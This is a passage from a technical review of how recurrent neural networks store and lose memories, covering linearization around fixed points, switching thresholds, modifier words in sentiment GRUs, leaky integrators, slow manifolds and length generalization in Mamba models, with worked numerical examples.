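Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) measured distances to the boundary in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*. They studied echo state networks that feed their output back into the network. The internal weights start out random, and training fits only the output weights. For each pair of memories, the paper defines a threshold as the shortest distance from the first memory to any state that settles into the second. Because inputs push the state in only a few directions, the paper also defines a second threshold that counts only the states the task's inputs can reach. The second threshold is never smaller than the first threshold.

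The simplest example from Ceni and colleagues is a two-neuron network built by hand for the two-bit flip-flop. Because of its weights, the network's state must be displaced by 1.39 to leave a memory with equal bits, but only by 0.49 to leave one with opposite bits. Full-size pulses are large enough for both, so tests that use them don't show the difference. With the weights given in the paper, a pulse of half the usual size can turn opposite bits into equal ones but cannot turn equal bits into opposite ones. A researcher who knew the thresholds could predict this failure.

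Linearization can badly underestimate the effect of a pulse in the same network. If the two neurons don't interact, each follows the update x → tanh(3x + 6u), where u is the input, and rests at about ±0.995, with the boundary at 0. A pulse of −1 moves a neuron from 0.995 to −0.995 in one step, a change of 1.99. The linear forecast is a change of only about 0.06, because tanh has a slope of just 0.010 at the resting point, which makes the input Jacobian about 0.06. The linear forecast also implies that a pulse needs a size of about 16 to reach the boundary, when a size of 0.50 is enough.

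The failure depends on which variable is treated as the state. Ceni and colleagues point out that such a network can be described equivalently by the total input to each neuron, v, instead of the neuron's activity. The update becomes v → 3·tanh(v) + 6u. The pulse then adds directly to the state, the resting point is at 2.985, and the forecast threshold is 2.985/6, or 0.50, which is correct. Linearizing the same network at the same resting point therefore gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 33 when the state is activity, but exact when it is total input. Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop uses total input as its state, so its pulses at least enter in proportion to their size.

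Ceni and colleagues found that the memories of a trained 500-neuron network lie in a plane, and that the network's state stays near this plane most of the time. The pulses push the state out of the plane, and switching takes place in a three-dimensional space around each memory. A description that kept only the directions with the most activity would discard the ones the network uses to switch. They estimated the thresholds without using a Jacobian, by running the network from a grid of 1,728 starting states around each memory until it settled.

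The distances still have some predictive use. Ceni and colleagues added increasing noise during testing to two networks that had performed the task about equally well, with mean squared errors near 10⁻⁴. One network, in which the grid had revealed two unwanted routes between memories, broke down at a noise level of 0.08. The other had no such routes and lasted until 0.14. The distances would suggest this order, but two selected networks can't establish a rule.

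Whether a pulse moves a network to another memory depends on the pulse's direction as well as its size. In the three-unit flip-flop network of *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, a push aimed at the desired memory failed to reach it, but a push of the same size aimed at the nearest part of the boundary between memories succeeded. In a 64-unit network, the paper's method found a push across the boundary that was shorter than the one along the straight line to the other memory. A threshold measured for one input channel therefore gives little guidance about a pulse in a new direction.

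### Two pulses in one equation

What happens when a pulse too weak to flip a memory is soon followed by another? A one-dimensional example allows an exact answer:

dx/dt = x − x³

The right-hand side is the velocity of the state x. It is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The points at −1 and 1 are attractors, and the point at 0 is a repeller that forms the boundary between them. The state starts at −1, receives a pulse that adds 0.6, and receives the same pulse again after a time T.

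The first pulse leaves the state at −0.4, short of the boundary at 0, and the state starts to fall back. The second pulse carries the state over the boundary and flips the memory if the state is still above −0.6 when the pulse arrives. The critical gap is therefore the time the state takes to fall from −0.4 to −0.6.

**Linearized at −1 alone.** The slope of x − x³ is 1 − 3x², which is −2 at this point. The displacement from −1 starts at 0.6 and decays as 0.6·e^(−2T). It reaches 0.4 when e^(−2T) = 2/3, so T = ½·ln 1.5 = 0.20. (The position of the boundary has to come from the fixed point at 0, because the linear system at −1 has only one resting state.)

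**Linearizing at the nearest fixed point** gives a total time of 0.33. At −0.4 the nearest fixed point is 0, where the slope is 1, so the state moves as −0.4·e^t and reaches the midpoint, −0.5, at t = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223. The nearest fixed point is then −1, and the distance to it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 in a further ½·ln 1.25 ≈ 0.112.

*Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* derives a function for this equation that gives exact travel times. Between the two attractors, the function is ψ(x) = x/√(1 − x²), and its magnitude grows as e^t along every trajectory. The magnitude is 0.436 at x = −0.4 and 0.75 at x = −0.6, so the state takes ln(0.75/0.436) = 0.54 time units to move from −0.4 to −0.6.

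With a gap of 0.4, both linear forecasts therefore have the memory surviving. The true state has fallen back only to −0.546 by then, and the second pulse lifts it to 0.054, from where it runs to +1. The same steps give the longest gap that still flips the memory for other pulse sizes:

| Size of each pulse | Linearized at −1 | Nearest fixed point | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
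| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.41 | 3.02 |

Switching the linearization point helps more for the larger pulses, because they leave the state close to 0, where it lingers. The linear system at 0 describes this lingering well, but the one at −1 does not capture it at all.

Both forecasts are too short in every row because each linear system makes the state return too fast. The true velocity is zero at −1 and at 0 and negative in between, and its curve bends upwards over this whole stretch, so it lies above its tangents at both ends. At −0.5, for instance, the true velocity is −0.375, while the tangent at 0 gives −0.5 and the tangent at −1 gives −1. Both forecasts will also be too short in any other one-dimensional system whose velocity curve bends only one way between the attractor and the boundary. A researcher relying on these forecasts would overestimate how well the memory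 withstands a burst of weak pulses.

A better expansion point would fix most of this. Linearizing at −0.5 and keeping the constant term gives a critical gap of 0.53. But the state is moving at nearly its top speed there, so a search for slow points would never return it. This is a good argument for the method of Smith and colleagues, in which a small network chooses each expansion point from the current state, although training also pushes those points towards fixed points. Keeping the quadratic term at −1 works less well because it overcorrects, giving a critical gap of 0.90.

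Long pulses cause an even larger error. With a constant input u, the velocity is x − x³ + u. As u grows, the left attractor and the boundary point move towards each other, and they meet and vanish at u = 0.385. Any stronger input will eventually flip the memory. In the linear system at −1, the state instead settles u/2 away from −1, so it reaches the boundary at 0 only if u is 2. Under the nearest-point rule, the required input is 1. Repeating the search for fixed points with the input on corrects this error, as in the decision network of Marraffa and colleagues.

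### Pulses at untrained moments

The timing of a pulse matters only because the network's state can change over time. If a network holds its memory at an attractor and has had time to settle, its state is the same early and late in a delay, so a distracting pulse has the same effect at either time. The linearized account therefore predicts that a distractor that fails to push the state across the boundary at one time will fail at any other, as long as the gap since the last pulse is several times the longest time constant at that attractor.

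The argument also applies to tasks other than flip-flops. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes networks trained on a delayed match-to-sample task, in which the network must report whether a second stimulus matches the first. Each stimulus moves the network to a new attractor, and the final attractor encodes both stimuli. Ordinary training on such a task does not determine where the boundaries between attractors lie relative to a distractor the network has never received. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020), networks trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs responded in several different ways to a second positive pulse.

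Some networks don't hold their memory at an attractor. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that receives one pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay. When they penalized large weights, the best solution was a single slowly decaying mode, much like a line attractor. When they penalized activity instead, the best solutions resembled a chain, in which each pattern of activity drives the next. The signal grows along the chain and reaches the output just when the response is due.

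The eigenvalues of a chain poorly predict how long it remembers an input. In the idealized version that Qian and Pehlevan analyse, all N eigenvalues are equal and the time constant is the delay divided by N. With 20 units, every mode should have decayed almost completely long before the response is due, yet the network's output is correct. This idealized chain also has only one eigenvector, so the forecasting formula can't be written as a sum over modes. The version with powers of the Jacobian still works, and it is exact for pulses of any size and spacing because the network is linear.

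Timing has the opposite effect in the two solutions. In the slow-mode network, a second pulse halfway through the delay adds to the first almost in full. In a 20-unit chain where pulses enter at the end farthest from the output, the second pulse has about 4% of the first's effect on the answer, because most of it arrives after the network has answered. However, the chain also amplifies noise inside the network. Qian and Pehlevan found that the solutions with the least activity were the most sensitive to noise. They also show that ordinary training from small initial weights leads to the slow mode, so an attractor is a sensible first guess for a network trained without a penalty on activity.

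### When one word changes the effect of the next

A sentiment network receives a new input at every step. If it only kept the running total described earlier, word order would hardly matter. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this by shuffling the words of each test review. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, fell by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the level of a model that only adds up word scores. Shuffling also lowered the accuracy of their other gated networks, but not of the one without gates. The running total explains most of the GRU's accuracy, and the last few points depend on context, as in "not bad" or "extremely good".

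They first studied context in an invented language where they knew the right answer. Its ordinary words have scores from −2 to 2. One modifier doubles the score of the next word, and another reverses the scores of the next four. A GRU trained to output the running total stored it along a line attractor, and each modifier pushed the state off the line, for one step with the first modifier and four with the second. During those steps the input Jacobian was different, so the same word moved the state differently.

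Linearization captured both parts of this mechanism, provided that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearized around the right state for each. The input Jacobian at the displaced state gave, on average, 92% of a word's full effect on the output. The displacement decayed along modes of the recurrent Jacobian on the line attractor. When they removed the part of the state that projected onto one very fast mode, the doubling of "bad" disappeared. Removing a pair of oscillating modes abolished the reversal of a "bad" that came several words after "not".

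The modifiers in the Yelp network were not known in advance, so the researchers computed how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian and kept those above a threshold. The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". After "not", positive words raised the output less and negative words lowered it less, while "the" had almost no effect on the words that followed it.

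Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where the modifiers left the state. The displacement decayed with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along one and 4.3 along the other (a token is a word or a punctuation mark). These time constants can be used to predict the effect of new spacings. Five tokens after a modifier, about 15% of its displacement should remain along the first direction and 31% along the second. After ten tokens, about 2% and 10% should remain. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that a modifier's influence lasts for tens of tokens, which seems long given these averages, though the effects of some modifiers decay more slowly.

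The additive formula cannot produce this effect, because it uses the same input Jacobian B whatever came before. The missing piece is the term in the expansion of F that contains both the displacement and the input. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write the input Jacobian at displacement d from the line attractor as

B(d) = B + (m₁·d)·A₁ + (m₂·d)·A₂ + …

Each vector m specifies one direction of displacement, and its matrix A gives the resulting change in the effect of every word. The correction is called bilinear because it is linear in the displacement and linear in the next input. One term captures 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words, two capture 96%, and three 98%.

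They obtained the vectors and matrices by regression on the network's Jacobians at the states that the modifier words produce. The percentages therefore measure how well the compact formula summarizes Jacobians they had already computed. Fitting the formula on half the modifiers and predicting the Jacobians for the other half would have tested it on unseen inputs. A high percentage for the Jacobian also doesn't guarantee an equally good forecast of the output after a whole review, for the same reasons that free-running forecasts drift.

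### Padding, starting states and removed directions

The first and last words of a review mattered more than those in the middle. The first few words have a stronger effect because the network's learned initial state lies off the line attractor, in the same region as the states that follow words like "extremely". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed this part of the initial state, test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Removing a random pair of directions had no effect.

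The additive formula is enough for words at the end of a review. Each word's effect on the output is large at first and then declines to a lower, lasting value, as in the earlier example with a fast and a slow mode. The researchers traced the decline to two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. To let the decline finish, they added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review, after which less than a tenth of the slower mode's contribution should remain. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points (20 reviews) on the test reviews and by 0.2 points on the training reviews.

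The padding adds no words and only delays the readout, so it changes only the timing, and its effect has the predicted sign. But a net loss of 20 reviews could easily arise by chance if the padding changed a few hundred classifications in both directions, and the paper doesn't report how many changed. The drop of about 1,000 training reviews is less likely to be due to chance. It also suggests that the emphasis on final words partly reflects what the network learned about those particular reviews.

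Removing the modifier directions throughout a review had a much larger effect. At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo deleted the part of the state that lay in a three-dimensional version of the modifier subspace. The network still added up word scores, but it treated "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" much like "awesome", and its accuracy dropped about as much as when they shuffled the words. Deleting three random directions made almost no difference.

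This is the strongest evidence in the study that the network handles context through these directions, because they were identified from changes in the Jacobian, and deleting them then disabled the predicted ability but not the other. The random control is somewhat weak. Three random directions in a large state space contain little of the network's activity, and the modifier directions may contain more. Deleting other directions with as much activity as the modifier directions would have been a fairer comparison.

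### What came from the network and what came from the reviews

Finally, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built the new effects into a model that adds up word scores. In the simplest version, each of 400 modifier words scales the scores of the words after it, with its own strength and decay time. This adds only 800 parameters to the roughly 90,000 word scores. Further versions give the modifiers up to three separate sets of word scores and treat the beginning and end of a review as modifiers too.

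| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word scores only | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With 400 modifiers | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With separate scores after modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With beginning and end effects as well | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

On Yelp, the 800 extra parameters close about half of the gap between the word scores and the GRU, and the full model closes about 90% of it. The accuracy of these models comes from parameters fitted to labelled reviews, so the table isn't evidence that the linearized account, with its bilinear correction, reproduces 90% of what the GRU gains from context.

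The parts of the study have quite different origins:

| Part of the account | Source of its numbers |
|---|---|
| Input Jacobians and the list of modifier words | The network's weights, at states it reaches after each word |
| Modifier directions and their time constants | The network's own responses to modifier words |
| Bilinear terms | Regression on the network's Jacobians |
| Scores, strengths and decay times in the augmented models | Training on labelled reviews |

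The augmented models take their general form and the choice of three sets of modified scores from the network analysis, but their numbers could differ from the GRU's in every detail. On IMDB, for example, the full model scores more than a point higher than the GRU, so it must classify some reviews differently.

The augmented models show that exponentially decaying modifiers work well for classifying reviews, and that people can learn this by studying a network. Testing whether the corrected formula forecasts the GRU itself would require running it with the network's own Jacobians, fitted bilinear terms and decay times, then comparing its output with the GRU's word by word on new reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report that comparison.

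## Integration windows longer than those in training

The pulses in a longer window can have the same sizes and spacing as in training, so that only the number of steps before the readout is new. That number is an exponent in the forecasting formula, so if the slowest eigenvalue differs slightly from 1, the resulting error may be small over the trained window but large enough to make the answer wrong over a longer one.

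### One eigenvalue over 50 steps and over 500

Take a network that has to add up its inputs, and suppose that its slowest mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99. A pulse keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its effect after 50 steps, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, after 500. If the input is 1 at every step, the stored total after n steps is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

Suppose a mode starts at zero, loses 1% of its stored total at each step, and receives an input of 1 per step. It holds 39.5 after 50 steps and 99.3 after 500, when the correct totals are 50 and 500. The stored total can never pass 100, because at 100 the mode loses as much per step as the input adds.

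| Eigenvalue | Pulse left after 50 steps | Pulse left after 500 steps | Total after 50 steps | Total after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.7% | 39.5 | 99.3 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% | 48.8 | 394 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 500 |
| 1.001 | 105% | 165% | 51.2 | 648 |

When an eigenvalue λ is close to 1, the relative error in what remains of a pulse after n steps is about n·(λ − 1), as long as that product is small. Forecasting over a window ten times as long with the same accuracy therefore requires knowing λ ten times as precisely. If λ is greater than 1, the linear forecast grows without limit, whereas a network of tanh units eventually saturates.

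A network trained on 50 steps could have the 0.99 mode and still look almost perfect. Suppose its training inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero, and training sets the readout to minimize the error in the final total. The best readout multiplies the stored value by 1.24. The output then accounts for 98% of the variance in the correct total, so removing the leak could add only the remaining 2%. Given a constant input of 1, this network outputs 49.0 after 50 steps, when the correct total is 50.

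After 500 steps, the same network outputs 123 instead of 500. On random inputs, even a readout refitted for the longer window could explain only 39% of the variance, because the stored value mostly reflects the last hundred or so inputs. The linearization predicts that the output will be too low, level off, and depend too much on recent inputs. A researcher can test all three predictions without retraining the network.

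### Why training leaves the eigenvalue slightly off

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how gradient descent produces a slow mode. They trained linear networks to output a running total of random noise, with the total leaking at a chosen rate. When the initial weights are small, one eigenvalue separates from the others during training and moves towards the value the task requires.

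They solved a simplified case exactly, with fixed input and output weights and a target that hardly leaks. In the limit of no leak, the network's own leak rate c falls with training time s as

c(s) = (c(0)³ − 9s/2)^(1/3)

and reaches zero at s = 2c(0)³/9. Because of the cube root, the leak falls fastest at the very end. After 99% of the necessary training time, the leak is still 22% of its initial value, and it falls to 1% only when a millionth of the time remains. Stopping slightly early can therefore leave a substantial leak. Their training objective also counts errors at every delay, however long. Training on a 50-step window puts no direct pressure on what happens after step 50, so it gives even less reason to expect an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

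Counting brackets is a stricter test, because a small error eventually gives the wrong count. LSTMs and networks of piecewise-linear units (ReLUs) can both count in theory. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) found in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* that LSTMs failed to count correctly on sequences much longer than those in training. The ReLU networks varied more and usually did worse.

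The same researchers then studied the simplest case, a single linear unit, in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023). They proved which conditions are necessary and sufficient for exact counting, and found that trained units generally did not meet them. The recurrent weight must be 1, and opening and closing brackets must move the state by equal and opposite amounts. If an opening bracket adds 1 and a closing bracket subtracts 0.99, a unit with a recurrent weight of exactly 1 is still off by 5 after 500 pairs. The input Jacobian therefore needs the same precision as the eigenvalue.

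### Noise along the slow mode

Noise inside the network adds another error. If independent noise with standard deviation σ enters a slow mode with eigenvalue λ at every step, its variance after n steps is σ²·(1 − λ²ⁿ)/(1 − λ²). With an eigenvalue of 1, the standard deviation is 7.1σ after 50 steps and 22.4σ after 500. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, it is 5.6σ after 50 steps and 7.1σ after 500. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) derives the same behaviour in continuous time, where the variance levels off if every mode decays.

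So a leak limits the noise, but only by making the network forget the signal too. Vastola and Rajan show that this can affect what a network learns. In their training objective, the penalty for noise is proportional to the square of the readout weight divided by the leak rate, so a leakier integrator has a lower penalty for a given readout weight. Noise can therefore shift the best leak rate away from the one the task requires. If the weights are also limited in size, strong enough noise makes it best to store nothing. A network trained with noise may forget faster than its task would suggest, so one has to compute its eigenvalues from its weights rather than infer them from the task description.

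### What remains of a broken line attractor

An exact line attractor needs a perfectly neutral mode at every point along it, and almost any change in the weights destroys this. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither unit negative is a fixed point, so the network can store any value of x₁ between 0 and 1. A neutral mode has eigenvalue 0 in continuous time, instead of 1 as in discrete time. Here the eigenvalues are 0 along the line of fixed points and −2 across it.

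Ságodi and colleagues calculated that when all four recurrent weights change by small random amounts, the line of fixed points has a 3/4 probability of becoming a single stable fixed point and a 1/4 probability of becoming two stable fixed points separated by a saddle. Some changes preserve a line of fixed points, but a random change has zero probability of being one of them.

After a small change in the weights, the state still moves only slowly along the line. Suppose the first unit's connection to itself, which is 0 in the equations above, becomes 0.01. A state off the line still returns with a time constant of about half a unit of time, but x₁ now grows by about 0.5% per unit of time. A stored value of 0.5 becomes 0.526 after 10 units and reaches the end of the line after about 140. The network therefore still has a usable memory for short delays, although every starting value above zero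 eventually ends up in the same place.

Ságodi and colleagues explain why this is typical with a special case of a theorem by Fenichel, which they call the persistent manifold theorem. A manifold here is a line, ring, sheet or higher-dimensional surface of states. The theorem applies to a manifold made entirely of fixed points. The manifold must be connected and bounded, the dynamics must be smooth, and nearby states must return to the manifold at a rate above some positive minimum everywhere along it. Then, after any sufficiently small change to the dynamics, a manifold of the same shape exists close to the old one. The new manifold still attracts nearby states, and a state on it moves along it and can leave only at its edges. This motion is slow, with a speed roughly proportional to the size of the change, so they call the new manifold a slow manifold.

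This theorem covers points with a neutral mode, which the Hartman–Grobman theorem leaves out. But it does not specify how small a change must be for the result to hold. In this form, it also does not cover a line of unlimited length, which a network would need to store an unlimited total.

The same thing happens to rings of fixed points, which can store an angle. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading. The ring broke into 2 to 12 isolated fixed points, but these points and the paths between them still formed a ring.

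Sussillo and Barak had seen this kind of robustness a decade earlier but had no explanation for it. They added random noise to the recurrent weights of their 100-unit moving-average network, using 50 noisy copies at each noise level and 1,000 trials per copy. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted visibly between pulses, but the average squared error stayed below 0.01. That is about 100,000 times the original error, but it means the output was typically off by no more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The sheet of slow points was in roughly the same place, although all its points had become faster and one fixed point now lay away from it.

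A rough estimate suggests why the network tolerated the weight noise. If the left and right eigenvectors of a neutral mode point in similar directions, weight noise of 0.006 typically shifts the mode's eigenvalue by no more than about 0.006 per second. A shift of that size would change a stored value by about 10% over 17.5 seconds, the middle of the task's range of gaps. Over 1,000 seconds, it would erase the value or drive the state into saturation.

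### Memory error and the speed of drift

Ságodi and colleagues also derive a limit on the error. Let v be the highest speed anywhere on the slow manifold. A state that starts on the manifold and receives no input or noise can travel at most v·t in time t, so averaged over all starting states,

mean distance from the stored state after time t ≤ v·t

A kind of converse also holds. If v is the top speed on an attracting slow manifold, subtracting the drift changes the dynamics by no more than v and turns the manifold back into an exact continuous attractor. The top speed is therefore an upper limit on how far a network is from perfect memory.

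A linearized account includes the speed at each of its points, because q is half the squared speed. It may miss the top speed, because drift along a ring is usually fastest between fixed points, where a search that minimises q may find no points.

Ságodi and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing the whole manifold. They trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. In one, the network receives an angular velocity for 256 steps and outputs the sine and cosine of the accumulated angle. In the other, it holds a target angle through a delay of 50 to 400 steps. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, and plain networks with one of three activation functions. They trained ten of each type at each of three sizes, with noise in the hidden state.

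They then ran 1,024 noise-free trials per network for 16 times the usual length. From each trial they kept the states whose speed had fallen below a thousandth of that trial's maximum, and fitted a closed curve through a sample of them. Fixed points are where the drift along this curve reverses direction. All the networks that had learned the tasks well had a slow manifold that matched the remembered angle, usually a ring of alternating stable points and saddles. A few instead stored the angle in slow cycles of activity.

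For the velocity task, the average memory error at 256 steps stayed below the limit set by the top speed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because distance cannot exceed top speed multiplied by time. The error could have exceeded the limit only if the researchers had measured the speed wrongly or the states had left the fitted ring. Ságodi and colleagues report no correlation between error and top speed, and they plot the growth of error over time against the limit for only two networks. Their results support top speed as a ceiling on the error for delays of about the trained length, but they do not show that it predicts which of two networks will do better at, say, twice that length.

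### Somewhat longer windows and the limit of long times

The limit becomes useless at very long delays, because v·t eventually exceeds the size of the ring. The error then depends on where the drift ends. On a ring with isolated stable points, each angle drifts to the stable point at the end of its stretch of the ring and stops.

A simple model separates the two regimes. Let a ring have N evenly spaced stable points, and let an angle θ drift towards the nearest one at 0.05·sin(Nθ) degrees per step. The top speed is then 0.05° per step for every N, so the limit on the error is 2.5° after 50 steps and 25° after 500. Solving the equation and averaging over all starting angles gives the actual errors:

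| Stable points | Time constant at each | Mean error after 50 steps | Mean error after 500 steps | Mean error in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 143 steps | 1.6° | 10.0° | 11.3° |
| 32 | 36 steps | 1.4° | 2.8° | 2.8° |

A test at 50 steps would hardly distinguish these networks, but at 500 steps one has more than three times the error of the other. The time constants also rank them in the wrong order, because the network whose slow mode decays four times faster ends up with the better memory. Its angles have less distance to drift. Predicting memory loss therefore requires both the time constant and the distance to the fixed point. The leaky integrator has only one fixed point, at zero, and everything it stores eventually decays to it.

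The trained networks behaved similarly. Ságodi and colleagues calculated where every stored angle ends up and found that the average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different final errors. When a network stores an angle as a position on a cycle, the angle keeps moving and the error can reach 180°. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that such cycles also arise on non-periodic delay tasks, and that the task and the learning rate influence whether a network uses cycles or slow points.

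Sussillo and Barak's moving-average network shows both time scales in one system. They ran it for 1,000 seconds from slow points with q of at most 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a speed of at most 0.00045 per second. At that speed the state would move no more than 0.013 during a normal 30-second trial, but up to 0.45 in 1,000 seconds, on a sheet a few units across. The sheet also contains two fixed points, one stable in both directions along the sheet and the other a saddle. If the drift continued long enough, most pairs of stored values would probably end at the stable point, and the network would give the same answer whatever pulses it had received. A search for exact fixed points alone would have found these two and suggested that the network had almost no memory, although it performs its actual task nearly perfectly.

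Noise changes which kind of ring is better. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tested trained networks for up to 2,048 steps. Their design, in which inhibition divides each unit's input, has an unusually flat ring with little drift. On the velocity task, its error kept growing for the whole run, which they attribute to a random walk along the ring. In GRUs, LSTMs and a version with subtractive inhibition, the ring had broken up into separate stable points. The error in these networks stopped growing after a small rounding error early on, because each stable point pulls the state back after a disturbance.

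The delay task helps separate the effect of the ring from that of the architecture. The divisive and subtractive networks both formed nearly continuous rings on this task, and their errors grew almost identically. The arrangement of fixed points therefore seems to explain the difference on the velocity task better than the type of inhibition does. However, isolated stable points can limit the error only until noise carries the state past a saddle, which will happen with enough noise or time.

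A forecast for a window two or three times the trained length should use the local drift, the slow eigenvalues and the noise, but a forecast for a hundred times the trained length needs all the stable points and the boundaries between their basins of attraction.

### Language models beyond their training length

Recurrent language models provide tests on a much larger scale. In Mamba, a widely used design, each step multiplies the state by numbers between 0 and 1 and adds a contribution from the current input. The multipliers also depend on that input, but for a given sequence of multipliers and contributions the update is exactly linear, so no linearization error accumulates in the state.

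In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) examined a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The spread of the values in its state nearly doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. One would expect this increase if some modes were still growing when the training sequences ended. Several such models also made worse predictions beyond the training length.

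Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that the models fail because they reach states they never encountered in training. To test this, they trained existing models for a further 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, and started each sequence from the final state of a different sequence. This extended good predictions from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. The state was larger than before at almost every position, so large accumulated values were not in themselves the problem. The eigenvalues can be used to predict how far the state will move, but not whether the rest of the model will process it correctly.

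Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, emphasize the eigenvalues more. They measured the size of the state in each layer of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a collection of mathematical texts, the largest value was 175 at 2,000 tokens, 893 at 4,000 and 1,331 at 8,000, after which it stayed near 1,150 up to 64,000. The levelling off is consistent with a leaky sum, but a forecast from fixed eigenvalues would have missed the jump from 175 to 893, because doubling the length of a steady input can at most double the total in a mode with a fixed eigenvalue of 1 or less. Something else must have changed, such as the multipliers or the layer's inputs.

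Lu and colleagues also changed the eigenvalues of trained models directly, shrinking the large ones and raising the small ones. This improved performance on long texts, including in cases where adjusting only the model's step size did not. The eigenvalues therefore affect performance on long texts, even though they don't fully determine how the state grows.

Training affects memory over long windows partly because the training signal passes backward through the same Jacobians. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, only 0.7% of the signal from an error reaches a state 500 steps earlier through that mode. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) rescaled this signal during training without changing the model's forward computation or training objective. On a task that combines remembering a rule with applying it repeatedly, accuracy at 16,000 to 128,000 tokens rose by an average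 of 6.58 percentage points. On a task with one fixed rule, almost none of the signal survived across about 895 positions, but the model could still learn the rule from nearby errors.

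## Mixed, intermediate and unseen contexts

Over a longer window, the network applies the same update more times. A new context cue changes the update itself. In a simple network it does this by adding a constant to each unit's total input:

h(t) = tanh(W·h(t−1) + A·x(t) + k)

where the cue sets the vector k. In a linear network, these constants would move the fixed point but leave the Jacobians alone, so the network would treat its inputs the same way in every context. With tanh, the constants also move each unit to a different part of its curve, where the slope is different. The recurrent Jacobian is W with each row multiplied by that unit's slope, and the input Jacobian is A with its rows multiplied in the same way.

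A fixed point and its Jacobians therefore apply to only one value of the cue. Words like "not" also change the effect of later inputs, but only temporarily, whereas a steady cue changes the dynamics for the whole trial.

### How one network handles two contexts

The standard example is the motion-or-colour task of Mante and colleagues. A monkey judged either the motion or the colour of a set of dots, depending on the appearance of the fixation point, and answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. During the task, the researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select eye movements.

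One might expect the brain to filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the neurons that decide. The recordings don't support this for motion. Strong irrelevant motion shifted the activity more than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. (For colour, the recordings from one of the two monkeys left early filtering possible.)

The trained network behaves similarly. It receives motion and colour at full strength in both contexts, and its cue consists of two inputs, one set to 1 and the other to 0. Mante and colleagues started it at fixed points on the line attractor for each context and gave it a one-millisecond pulse. A motion pulse at first moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, it moved further in the same direction if motion was relevant and returned to roughly where it had started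 if it was not.

The selection vector explains the difference. Suppose that three coordinates measure the state's position along the line, along a motion direction and along a colour direction. A motion pulse moves the state by (0.5, 1, 0) and a colour pulse moves it by (0.5, 0, 1). Let the selection vector be (1, 0.5, −0.5) in the motion context and (1, −0.5, 0.5) in the colour context. Once the fast modes have decayed, the distance moved along the line is the dot product of the pulse and the selection vector:

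| Pulse | Movement along the line at first | Final movement, motion context | Final movement, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Only the selection vector changes with context here, while the pulses and the line's direction stay the same. That change is enough to admit one input and reject the other.

The linear systems closely followed the full network's response to these pulses. This is a modest success with new inputs, since the network was trained on noisy inputs that lasted the whole stimulus period. But the published comparison uses only the two trained cues, and it averages over fixed points, so errors at individual points may cancel.

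### Two forecasts for a half-and-half cue

To predict what such a network would do with both context inputs at 0.5, one could average the accounts for the two trained cues. Alternatively, one could set both context inputs to 0.5 and search for fixed points again.

In the three-coordinate example, the average of the two selection vectors is (1, 0, 0), so each pulse would move the state by 0.5. Interpolation therefore predicts that the network would add up both inputs at half strength. Nothing in the training requires this behavior, though it seems plausible.

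A smaller example shows where the two forecasts differ. Suppose that one input reaches the rest of the network through a tanh unit, and that a cue c between 0 and 1 sets the unit's resting total input to 2(1 − c). The slope of tanh at that point multiplies any small input, so the gain is

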